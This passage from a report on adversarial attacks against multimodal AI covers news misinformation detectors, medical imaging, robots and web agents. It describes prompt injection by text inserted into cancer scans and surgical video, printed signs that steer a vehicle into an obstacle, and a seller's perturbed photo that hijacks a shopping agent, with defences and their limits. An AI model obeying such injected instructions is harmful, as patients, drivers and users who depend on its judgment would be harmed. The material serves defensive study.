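One might hope to escape these limits by detecting attacks instead of answering correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that this gains at most a factor of two in the budget. Suppose that a classifier with a detector labels a clean image correctly and, for every change up to ε, either gives the right label or rejects the image. Anyone could in principle turn it into a classifier that needs no rejections and withstands changes up to ε/2:

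1. If the system accepts the received image, keep its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and use that image's label.

The search always finds an image the system accepts, because the clean original lies within ε/2 of the input. That image is at most ε from the original, so the system's label for it is correct. The search is far too slow for real networks. But extra computing time has not so far produced robust classifiers, so Tramèr argues that a claim of robust detection deserves as much suspicion as the claim of robust classification it implies.

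He applied this check to 14 published detectors. The results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, and later attacks completely broke many of these detectors. A buyer can apply the same check to a vendor's claims. For example, 90% robust accuracy with detection on ImageNet at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The TeCoA encoder described earlier reached 44.3% at 4/255.

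Detectors can still be useful despite the theorem. A detector may catch the attacks that people use without withstanding every possible one, and the factor of two is a real gain. The proof also covers only systems that see nothing but the image, so it doesn't apply to checks that use other evidence, such as phoning the photographer.

### Changes outside the guarantee

A certificate guarantees that the model gives the same answer for every image within a distance $R$ of the one the service received. If an attacker changed the original by less than $R$, the answer is the same as it would have been for the original. If they changed it by more, the attack may have produced a wrong answer that is still certified. Even an unaltered image can have a certified wrong label, because the certificate doesn't show that the model's answer is correct.

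The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because it relies on a sample of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues capped this chance at 0.1% per image. At a million images a day, that would allow up to 1,000 invalid certificates daily.

Inserted text usually falls far outside the certified set. If lettering covers 1% of a 224 × 224 image and shifts the colour values of those pixels by half their range, the change has a length of about 19. A larger certified radius would also be a problem, because it could include some small changes that alter what the picture shows. A 3 and an 8 in a distant house number might differ in six pixels. Changing their 18 colour values by half the range gives a length of 2.1, so a model with a certified radius of 3 would have to read both numbers the same way.

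False context involves no perturbation. Someone can send a genuine photograph of a 2019 flood and claim it shows one from this morning. The model may describe the water and stranded cars correctly, with a valid certificate, and the published story would still be false.

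## Evidence from news: task tests and records of use

Misinformation detectors are meant to catch posts such as an old flood photograph with a new caption. They analyse a post's picture and text together, and some also search the web for evidence. In a 2026 test of six such detectors, average accuracy fell from 83% to 69% when researchers replaced the picture with a similar AI-generated one, and to 55% when they also planted false headlines among the search results. An attacker could make both changes without access to the detector's weights.

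News assistants in public use also make many mistakes when nobody is attacking them. These mistakes provide a baseline for judging attacks but also make a successful attack harder to recognise.

### Altering the picture, the text or both

Raza, Vayani and colleagues (2025), in *VLDBench Evaluating Multimodal Disinformation with Regulatory Alignment*, collected 31,339 news articles with their main pictures from 58 sources. GPT-4o labelled each one as likely or unlikely disinformation, and 22 experts reviewed the labels. The researchers then tested 19 open models, nine that take only text and ten that also take images. The most accurate, an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision, was right 74.8% of the time.

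They tested 15 of the models on altered articles. They changed the text with synonyms, misspellings and added negations, and the pictures with blur, noise and resizing. In a third test they created a mismatch, for example by swapping in a picture from another article. In the last they altered text and picture together. The table shows the average loss in F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision $P$ with the share $R$ of disinformation that the model catches:

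$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

| Change | Seven text-only models | Eight models that also read images |
|---|---|---|
| Text altered | 3.2 points | 2.3 points |
| Picture altered | 2.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Text and picture mismatched | 6.1 points | 6.2 points |
| Text and picture both altered | 10.6 points | 11.1 points |

The measurements or the table contain an error, so the smaller differences mean very little. The text-only models lost 2.5 points when only the picture changed, although they never receive it, and two different models, InternLM2 and InternVL2, have identical figures in every column. These problems also cast doubt on the apparent finding that altering both text and picture does twice as much damage as the two separate changes added together.

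The labels are also questionable. They mark 57% of the articles as likely disinformation, although the collection draws on the Associated Press, Reuters and The Washington Post. It is hard to believe that each of those articles uses a verifiably false claim or manipulated element to persuade readers, as the researchers' definition requires. A program that always answered "likely disinformation" would match the labels 57% of the time, more often than four of the nine text-only models did.

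Some of the changes may also alter the correct answer. If someone inserts "not" into a false report that a dam collapsed, the sentence may become true. A genuine article may become misleading when paired with the wrong picture. If the test keeps the original label in such cases, it marks a model's correct answer as wrong.

None of these changes was adaptive. Blur and noise are the same for every model, so the 3-point loss doesn't show how the models would cope with a real attack on the picture. Raza and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 Vision on a different kind of source, 1,000 Reddit posts. Its F1 fell by 5.7 points without any attack, about the same loss as from mismatched pictures.

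### Rewritten news and planted evidence

Li, Wu and colleagues built a better-controlled test in *Drifting Away from Truth* (AAAI 2026). They started with 2,000 genuine news items and 2,000 fakes that paired a real picture with a caption from a different report. Much as in the flood example, the picture and caption in each fake are authentic and only the combination misleads. They then used GPT-4o to rephrase or falsify captions and an image generator to draw new pictures, which brought the total to 16,000 items.

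The researchers tested three general models and three misinformation detectors (CMIE, SNIFFER and LEMMA). The detectors also received evidence from a web search. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on the original items, on versions with a newly generated picture, and on those same versions with false evidence added. Half the items were genuine, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Original items | Generated picture | Generated picture and false evidence |
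|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.3% | 64.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3% | 72.4% | 66.7% |
| Qwen-VL | 73.7% | 63.7% | 37.2% |
| CMIE | 90.9% | 72.4% | 66.8% |
| SNIFFER | 84.3% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| LEMMA | 79.6% | 68.9% | 41.9% |

Rephrasing the caption had little effect. Replacing the picture with a generated one reduced accuracy more, because the model may interpret the new picture differently and a web search for it may no longer find the pages that carried the original. Accuracy fell most on genuine news. On average, the detectors recognised 89% of genuine items with the original picture and 64% with a generated one. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 76% to 36%.

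Some of these apparent mistakes may be defensible. One original picture showed Prince Harry on military service in Afghanistan. GPT-4o-mini's response described the generated version as a soldier in an Apache helicopter and cited the lack of any mention of helicopters in the caption as a problem. Three graduate students had judged that nearly all of a sample of generated versions kept the core meaning of the originals, but a picture desk wouldn't accept a computer-generated soldier as a photograph of Prince Harry. If a newsroom requires news pictures to be real photographs, "fake" is the right verdict on many items labelled genuine in the test.

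The result for false evidence doesn't have this problem, because the pictures stayed the same between the last two columns. In one fake item, the caption named the racehorse trainer Nicky Henderson and his winning horse Bobs Worth, but the picture came from another story. At first, the web search returned pages about horse breeding, and Claude called the connection fabricated. After the researchers added a made-up headline about Henderson and Bobs Worth, Claude found no obvious contradiction.

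Three of the six detectors did worse than guessing when given false evidence. Li and colleagues conclude that the specialised systems were more stable than the general models. Of the specialised systems, SNIFFER lost only 3 points, but LEMMA lost 27, more than any other detector, so a newsroom shouldn't assume that a specialised product resists planted evidence.

The researchers put the false headlines directly into the search results, so the test measures the damage after an attacker has got a page into the results, not how hard it is to get one there. On the other hand, all the detectors faced the same set of generated pictures. An attacker with access to one detector could try several and keep the one that worked best, so the figures don't give the worst case.

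Restricting a chatbot's search can keep out planted pages. ChatEurope (2026), a joint project of European media organisations, runs a news chatbot that searches only its partners' articles. A false claim from a planted page could then reach the chatbot only if a partner repeated it. In its own account of 16 months of use and nearly 89,700 messages, ChatEurope reports that the approach works as long as the articles contain the answer. They often won't contain it when a verification desk is checking a new picture from a stranger.

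### A change of tone

Text-only detectors can be just as easy to mislead. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) had a language model rewrite articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone and told it not to change any facts. They used 90 articles on politics and 1,584 celebrity stories, half of them fake.

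In one test, researchers made the genuine articles more negative and the fake ones more positive. The F1 score of RoBERTa, a small language model trained to detect fake news, fell from 81.3 to 59.8 on politics and from 74.1 to 58.0 on celebrity stories. Llama 3.1, which had no special training for the task, lost only 4 to 5 points, but it started lower, at 72.7 and 54.4.

The change in tone may not explain the whole drop. An expert compared ten of the negative versions with their originals and found changed facts in three, mostly because the language model had altered quotations. If a genuine article now contains an invented quotation, flagging it is not entirely a mistake.

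The expert found no changed facts in ten neutral versions, so the results for neutral rewriting are easier to interpret. Llama originally caught 22 of the 45 fake political articles, but 10 of those 22 passed as genuine after neutral rewriting. The model apparently associates a calm tone with reliable reporting, a reasonable assumption that attackers can exploit.

Training against one kind of rewriting didn't reliably protect against another. SheepDog, an earlier detector, was trained on articles rewritten in the styles of different publishers. It did better than RoBERTa on the positive and negative versions, but on neutral celebrity stories its F1 fell from 77.1 to 39.6 because it labelled almost every story fake. Adversarially trained vision encoders have a similar weakness when an attack goes beyond the changes used in their training.

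Tahmasebi and colleagues propose a detector that first rewrites every article in a neutral tone, in training and in use. It scored 87.8 on the neutral political articles, but that is only four more correct verdicts out of 90 than SheepDog, too few to show much. It scored 78.3 on the neutral celebrity stories, a large improvement on SheepDog.

This defence is a form of input preprocessing for text, and it hasn't been tested against an adaptive attack. The rewriting followed a fixed instruction and used no feedback from the detector. An attacker who knew about the neutral rewriting could leave the tone alone and look for other features that make an article seem reliable, testing drafts on a copy of the system.

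### Direct attacks on image detectors and transcription

Attackers with access to a detector's weights can do far more. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a detector of AI-generated images that had a ROC-AUC of 0.95. Changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a step of 1/255, reduced the ROC-AUC to 0.0005, which means the detector almost always rated a generated image as more likely to be genuine than a real photograph. A transfer attack, which does not require the detector's weights, reduced it to 0.22.

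These attacks used the detector's own sensitivities or those of a substitute, but they didn't have to adapt to any added defence. Image generators and detectors have changed greatly since 2020, so the figures don't describe a product on sale today. The same method could in principle make a real photograph look generated by pushing the detector's score the other way.

Transcription is open to the same kind of attack, using altered audio instead of images. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open transcription system, with access to its weights. They made it transcribe recordings as phrases of their choosing with a 100% success rate, although each altered recording was more than 99.9% similar to the original. The attack failed when the audio was played through a loudspeaker and recorded again, but a newsroom that receives audio as a file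 wouldn't have that protection.

In a more recent attack, described in *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed a 0.64-second sound for Whisper, OpenAI's open transcription model. When they added it to the start of a recording, the model produced no text for more than 97% of speech samples. Like Parekh's universal patch for images, the same sound worked on different recordings.

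A journalist waiting for a transcript would notice that it was empty, but in an archive of thousands of hours, the interview would just never appear in a search. A program that flags recordings with audible speech but no transcript would easily catch this attack. It wouldn't catch the 2018 attack, which produces ordinary sentences, so somebody has to check important quotations by listening to the recording.

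### How often news assistants are wrong without an attack

For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study with the BBC, 22 public service media organisations in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, each organisation asked the free version of each assistant the same 30 news questions. Its journalists then assessed the answers, which totalled 2,709 across all organisations.

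They found at least one significant issue, meaning something that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The EBU gives separate figures for each assistant:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
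| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34%. People could easily misread the 45% figure as the share of answers that contained a falsehood. The 20% figure for accuracy is closer to that share, and it is still very high for a news service.

How often answers had significant issues depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Fast-moving stories were among the hardest, and they are also the ones for which newsrooms receive the most pictures from strangers.

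The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) collects examples of the mistakes. After Pope Francis died, one assistant still named him as the current pope, although the article it cited had the correct information about Leo XIV. A reader would see a false statement next to a link to a reliable source, just as they would after a successful attack.

At least for the BBC, the share of answers with a significant issue is falling. It was 51% in the BBC's earlier test and 37% in the comparable part of this study. The EBU was still using the 2025 results as its reference point in July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported its call for AI companies to answer for the accuracy of their news. Several newer tests by other groups give a more current but less clear picture.

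Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark run by the British fact-checking organisation. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, Full Fact put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually right but could change from one day to the next. In mid-September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. A newsroom that tests a model on a single day could miss such mistakes.

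Estimates of how often chatbots made errors about the US elections of November 2026 differed widely. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) reports that Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers from eight models. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers from seven chatbots. Forum AI has not published enough detail about its method to explain the gap, but the two groups probably asked different questions and defined errors differently. The choice of threshold similarly affected the success rates of attacks on commercial models.

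All these tests used written questions, so they don't measure how often a model misdescribes a photograph. A newsroom needs to measure that rate on its own pictures before it can say how much an attack increases it.

### Authentic photographs in the Iran war

During the war in Iran in March 2026, people used what looked like technical analysis to discredit real photographs. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes two cases.

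The photojournalist Erfan Kouchari took pictures after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March, and The Telegraph and The Guardian published them. A user on X then posted coloured "heatmaps" of the pictures, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and claimed that AI had very likely generated all the pictures. Two image forensics specialists who examined the heatmaps found them implausible, and one believed that the heatmaps themselves were AI-generated.

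Kouchari published his originals next to the edited versions. The editing was heavy, and anlen and Alimardani note that filters with AI enhancement can confuse automatic detectors. A real detector might therefore have raised a false alarm on these pictures even without an attack. Better evidence came from a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, who had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position.

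The other case concerned a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran, published on 9 March. An account on X called it fabricated and posted results from real forensic tools, including error level analysis, which is used to find areas of a picture that respond differently to compression. It also posted a "normal map", made with a 3D graphics tool that turns the brightness changes in any flat photograph into a coloured pattern. The pattern gives no information about whether a photograph is authentic. The thread had more than 600,000 views.

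Neither case involved an adversarial perturbation, and nobody needed to alter the photographs or fool a detector, because the audience couldn't tell a meaningful analysis from a meaningless one. A robust detector would have made no difference to the invented heatmaps. The newsrooms' best defence was evidence from outside the image, such as the original files and the second photographer's pictures.

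If a newsroom publishes a suspicion score from its own detector without explaining the false-alarm rate, others can present the score as proof that a real picture is fake. When the detector flags a picture, the newsroom should check the picture's origin and publish the result of that check rather than the score.

### Cheaper means or unnoticed attacks

None of these records contains a confirmed case of someone using a pixel-level perturbation against a news system. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because the records were not designed to detect one. The broadcasters assessed answers to written questions, and the Iran cases became known because the accusers posted their claims publicly. An incident database can include such an attack only if someone has recognised and reported it.

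There may be no confirmed cases because attackers have easier methods. Perturbations deceive only models, so an attacker who wants to deceive readers can do it more directly by putting a false caption on an old photograph. The tests on news tasks support this explanation. A public image generator was enough to lower the accuracy of six detectors, and a simple instruction to change an article's tone got fake news past other detectors. In Iran, invented heatmaps raised doubts about real photographs.

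Lack of motive is a more likely explanation than computing costs, because attacks on commercial models take only minutes to prepare, and few attackers have had much to gain from a wrong caption in a newsroom's internal system. That could change as newsrooms publish more AI-written text without checking it. Attackers already have a clearer motive in tasks such as image moderation, where they need a picture that looks right to people but that a machine misreads.

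The other explanation is that attacks happen and nobody recognises them. Suppose a newsroom's model describes 10,000 pictures a month and gets 5% of them wrong without any attack. That makes 500 mistakes, and chance alone typically moves the monthly total by about

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 22.$$

Ten successful attacks would be too few to notice against this variation. They would account for only 10 of the 510 mistakes, so an editor who found a wrong description would have good reason to attribute it to ordinary model error rather than an attack.

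Readers are unlikely to detect an attack. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports a survey in 27 markets for the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, in which only 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. Even those who do will usually find a photograph that looks normal.

For attacks meant to deceive the public, the better explanation seems to be that attackers use easier methods. Such attacks work only if many people see the result, and somebody may then investigate. The possibility of unnoticed attacks deserves more weight for archives and moderation, where the attacker wants a picture to go unfound or unflagged, and a successful attack gives nobody anything to report.

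A newsroom can narrow this uncertainty for its own systems by keeping original files and testing a random sample of those from unknown senders. If a perfect detector found no attacks in 3,000 pictures, the true rate would probably be below 0.1%. If the detector caught half of all attacks, the true rate would probably be below about 0.2%. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the pictures, staff would have about 30 to examine by hand, which would take a few hours.

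## Evidence from medicine, driving and web agents

An attacker may gain little from a wrong caption in a newsroom's internal system, but a wrong diagnosis, driving command or purchase can do direct harm. In tests, inserted instructions made GPT-4o miss 89% of cancers, and a printed sign made it send a robotic vehicle towards an obstacle about nine times in ten. Slightly altering a product photo let attackers take over a web agent in up to 67% of tasks. Many of the tested models are now old, but some newer ones had similar weaknesses.

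### Instructions inserted into cancer images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, asked four commercial models to describe 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscopy and skin photography. They inserted an instruction to say that the organ looked healthy, either in the text prompt, on the image itself or on another image shown just before it. The lettering on the images was large, very faint or tiny.

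This attacker doesn't need access to the model, only to the image or prompt before the model receives it. For example, an outside radiology practice might send scans on an unprotected disc, or a malicious browser extension might alter what a doctor submits. The table shows how often the models missed the cancer. The attack success rate is roughly the increase in misses.

| Model | Missed without attack | Missed under attack | Attack success rate |
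|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

These models were too unreliable for hospital use even without an attack. The test also couldn't measure how often they raise false alarms, because every image contained a cancer, so a model that always reported cancer would have scored perfectly.

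Faint lettering worked about as well as large lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core. It was much less effective on Claude 3, which missed 14% of cancers with faint lettering and 69% with large lettering. Claude 3 may have been unable to read the faint text. If so, a model that reads text better, as a verification desk would want, also gives attackers more ways to hide an instruction.

Clusmann and colleagues tried three defences: instructing the model to answer ethically, having a second copy of the model look for malicious content and correct the first answer, and doing both. Only the ethical instruction on Claude 3.5 clearly helped, but the attack still succeeded in 27.8% of cases, down from 64.8%. The second copy received the same image with the same inserted text, so it could make the same mistake.

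Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), two of whom worked on the earlier study, followed it up with surgical video in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. They used 100 short clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding or a piece of gauze left in the patient. When false text stayed on screen throughout the clip, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% to 50% and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. Text that appeared only briefly, at the start or end, did less damage, reducing Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to between 71% and 73%.

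The false text could also cause false alarms. On ten clips without bleeding, it lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%. On ten clips with bleeding, asking the models to reason step by step raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. Ten clips are too few to settle whether reasoning helps, so a hospital shouldn't count on it as a defence.

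### Pixel changes in medical images

A model that resists inserted text may still be easy to mislead with a perturbation. Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, tested both attacks on 18 cancer images from the same six types of imaging. They computed the transferred perturbations on open general-purpose and medical encoders.

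| Model | Success of inserted instructions | Success of transferred perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 38% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 69% | 17% |

MedGemma, an open medical model, resisted inserted instructions best but was the second most vulnerable to perturbations. It is the only one of the four whose weights an attacker can download, and using those weights raised the attack success rate above 80%. The short conference report doesn't give a perturbation budget or test any defences. The test used only 18 images, so the 6% for Claude Sonnet 4 is about one image, and the true rate could plausibly be one in four.

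Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, altered only patches of a scan's background, within 16/255, and left the diagnostically important area unchanged. This makes a doctor less likely to notice the alteration, which might otherwise stand out because many scans are grey and smooth. The perturbation was designed to draw the model's attention to the background. In one example, a model described a brain scan with a possible tumour as completely normal.

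A language model scored the false diagnoses from 0 to 1, with higher scores for subtle and plausible changes. When the perturbation limit was raised from 4/255 to 16/255, the score rose from 0.33 to 0.48 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.74 on a Qwen model. The comparison with rival attacks on GPT-5 is unreliable, because the best rival's combined score is 0.225 in the paper's text but 0.33 in its table.

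Ghosh and colleagues also tested added noise and ComDefend, a purifier that had only a moderate effect in the tests on commercial models. With such defences, the score fell from 0.75 to about 0.51 on the Qwen model and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on a medical model. The researchers apparently didn't adapt the attack to the defences. Cropping a scan to the important area would remove this perturbation, but somebody has to know where that area is, and an attacker who expected the crop could alter the area itself.

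Giving a model a written report along with the image can limit the damage from an attack, though it may not solve the problem. Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, trained classifiers to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. An attack at about 8/255 reduced the image classifier's F1 score to zero. The score of a system that combined this classifier's prediction with one based on the report fell only from 93.7 to 92.3.

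The researchers conclude that combining images and text makes a system more robust. But the reports included the radiologist's findings and impression, which often contained the answer, so the system could do well while largely ignoring the X-ray. When the researchers also replaced words in the reports with synonyms, the F1 score fell to 31.3. A doctor would have noticed some of the replacements, such as "the lungs are authorize", but the system clearly depended on the text. A newsroom that gives a model the sender's caption along with the photograph is at greater risk, because a hostile sender also writes the caption.

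### Printed signs in front of robots

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested printed signs against a small robotic vehicle with a camera. They put a second vehicle directly in its path, so the model's correct command was to stop, and placed a sign with an instruction to proceed on or beside the second vehicle. The attacker didn't have the model's weights but knew the instructions the model had been given, and could try different wordings and colours on photographs before printing anything.

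Without a sign, GPT-4o gave the command to proceed for 4% of the camera's photographs. With a sign on the obstacle it did so for 88%, and with a sign nearby for 92.5%. For InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, the corresponding figures were 17%, 54% and 42%. The photographs covered different positions and lighting, so the attack didn't depend on one particular setup. In one answer, GPT-4o recognised that moving forward could cause a collision, but treated the sign as evidence that doing so was safe.

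The researchers also tested a simulated drone that had to land on either a clear roof or one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof until they put a sign on the other roof saying it was safe to land there. The drone then chose the dangerous roof in 92% of runs.

Burbano and colleagues leave defences to future work, but Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues tested three defences in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026). They photographed a table with toy fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked models to plan how a robot arm should put a fruit in the blue basket. On the table was a printed note with a different instruction for the robot. They used 20 notes, three table arrangements and three versions of the command, and repeated each combination ten times.

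Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, but notes written as if from an operator or a safety system succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the command. Surprisingly, stating the full sorting rule in the command made the attacks on Gemini more successful, perhaps because it gave the note a rule to replace. Models mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks, so they had read it correctly and followed it. The table gives the attack success rates over all 20 notes.

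| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Asking the model again to check its plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all detected text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The zero success rates are based on less evidence than the number of trials suggests. Each model was tested in 180 different situations, and the ten repetitions used a setting that keeps its answers nearly the same. Even with no successes in 180 independent situations, a true success rate of up to 1.7% would still be plausible. The notes also weren't designed to get past the defences. An attacker who knew about the text detector could look for lettering that the detector misses but the model can still read.

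The second check worked much better here than in the oncology study, probably because the robot's checker could compare the plan with the operator's command, which named the blue basket. The checker in the oncology study had no trusted statement of what the scan showed. A newsroom's checker would usually lack one too, because newsrooms ask a model to describe a picture when they don't already have a reliable description of it.

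Covering text would also stop the model from reading warehouse labels or medicine packets, as Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge. On the road it could be dangerous. In two examples from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected driving model obeyed a billboard telling it to turn right and drove on past a "Road Closed" sign. Removing all the text would prevent the first mistake, but the model would still drive past the closure unless it recognised it some other way.

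Patches that contain no written instructions can also mislead these systems, and covering text wouldn't remove them. In *PhysPatch* (2025), a patch designed to be mistaken for a stop sign changed the driving decision in 37.4% of tests on GPT-4o and 38.5% on LLaVA-1.6. Stopping when the system is uncertain is therefore not always safe, because an attacker may want the car to brake on a clear road. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that an attacker who saw only the start of a robot's movement could compute a patch that disrupted the rest, including on real robots.

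### A seller's photo and a web agent

Web agents act for their users on pages that contain other people's images. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) built 200 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a classified-advertising site and a forum. The attacker was an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who could alter one of their own images within a perturbation limit of 16/256. That image usually covered less than 5% of the page. The attacker's goals included making the agent add the seller's product to the basket or give its user false information about it.

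The most successful attack exploited the small open captioning model that many agents used to describe images for a larger commercial model. The attacker could download the captioning model and compute the perturbation with full access to it. The attack succeeded in 67% of tasks with GPT-4V and 31% with GPT-4o.

Wu and colleagues traced how far the attack spread through the agent. Suppose one part of the agent passes a piece of information $c$ to the next. They set $A(c) = 1$ if a later part that trusted $c$ completely would carry out the attacker's goal, and $A(c) = 0$ otherwise. The average,

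$$\lambda = \mathbb{E}[A(c)],$$

can be compared before and after each part. For the agent with GPT-4o, it was 0.92 for the captions and 0.31 for the final actions, so GPT-4o acted on about a third of the false captions.

When GPT-4o wrote the captions itself, the attacker had to use a transfer attack computed on four CLIP models. It corrupted 38% of the captions and succeeded in 19% of tasks. When GPT-4o saw only the screenshot, the attack succeeded in 10% of tasks. In a separate test with other text on the page, success rose from 13% when the image was a sixteenth as wide as the screenshot to 38% when it was half as wide. A phone screen, where one product photo can fill much of the view, may therefore be easier to attack.

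Checking steps could make attacks less or more successful. One agent had an evaluator, a second model that judged whether the user's task was complete and could make the agent try again. Attack success fell from 31% to 25% when the evaluator received a correct description of the altered image, but rose to 36% when it received the false one. In the second case, the evaluator sometimes rejected a correct attempt, and its feedback directed the agent to do what the attacker wanted. Another agent scored several possible actions before choosing one. Attacks on it succeeded 26% of the time when the scoring model received the correct description and 38% when it didn't.

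Telling the model to ignore suspicious instructions had no benefit, and rewording the text before the model read it reduced the attack success rate only from 31% to 27.5%. Having GPT-4o caption every image separately and replace any contradictory text brought the captioner attack close to zero. But a transfer attack had already corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's captions, so an attacker who knew about this check might still succeed in up to 38% of tasks. Captioning every image is also expensive, since 70% of the pages had more than ten images.

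These figures apply only when the agent sees the image, because each test began on the page that contained it. They also describe agents from 2024. Newer agents may be better protected, but the transfer attacks of 2026 also work far better than those available to Wu and colleagues. Anyone deploying a current agent should test it with a current attack, on full pages rather than isolated pictures.

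A low attack success rate is also less reassuring for a web agent than for a scan, because many agents can visit the same listing. If the attack worked on one visit in ten, 1,000 visits would produce about 100 successful attacks. The seller could also test several altered images on their own copy of the agent and post the one that worked best.

### How the settings compare with news

The table compares typical cases. The answers for a particular service may differ, especially if it lets a model act without approval.

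| Setting | Who supplies the image | Time before an error takes effect | Person between output and harm | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News pictures for publication | Often a stranger | Minutes or hours | Usually an editor | Partly, with a correction |
| News archives | Staff, agencies and strangers | Up to years | Usually nobody | Yes, once someone finds it |
| Cancer imaging | The hospital or an outside practice | Days to months | A doctor | Sometimes, if found early |
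| Surgery | The hospital's own camera | Seconds | A surgeon, with little time | Often not |
| Driving and robots | Anyone who can place an object in view | Seconds or less | Often nobody | Not after a collision |
| Web agents | Sellers, advertisers and other users | Seconds | Only if the agent asks | Depends on the action |

Hospitals control their scanners and cameras, which newsrooms often don't, so they can have each device sign its images and reject any that are altered on the way to the model. This may be especially valuable for surgical video, since Zhang and colleagues list tampering between the endoscope and the model among the realistic attacks. As with news photographs, a signature doesn't help if an outside practice signs its own altered scans, or if a car's camera accurately records an attacker's road sign.

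Many of the checks a newsroom can use are too slow when an error takes effect within seconds. PDA, which tests a model with several versions of a question, took 15.5 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel more than 200 metres. An adversarially trained encoder adds no such delay, so it matters more in such cases than in a newsroom.

A car also needs a safety system that the multimodal model can't overrule. In the test by Burbano and colleagues, a distance sensor that stopped the vehicle in front of any obstacle wouldn't have read the sign. Attackers have fooled distance sensors such as laser scanners with false signals, but they would have to fool both the sensor and the model, which rely on different measurements.

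In cancer imaging, a doctor usually has time to look at the scan, and Clusmann and colleagues recommend that people check critical decisions. A false report of a tumour will probably lead to another test, which can reveal the mistake. A false report that everything is normal may lead to no further tests, so the cancer could go unnoticed for months, like a wrongly tagged photograph in an archive but with far worse consequences. A doctor who examines every scan before reading the model's report therefore gives much better protection than one who checks only the scans it flags.

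Whether someone can undo the error matters most for web agents, because the user can decide in advance what the agent may do. If an agent can fill a shopping basket but needs approval to pay, an altered photo can still mislead it, but the user has a chance to notice before losing money. Approval works only if the user sees what the agent is about to buy, from whom and at what price, rather than the agent's summary. Approval doesn't protect a user who only asks for information, because the false answer is itself the harm.

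A newsroom can move from one row of the table to another without changing its model. If an agent chooses a stranger's picture, writes the caption and publishes both, nobody checks the output before readers see it, and the newsroom is more like the web agent's user than a verification desk. Letting the agent prepare a draft but not publish it would restore the editor's check, though publication would be somewhat slower.

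## Release tests, standards and law

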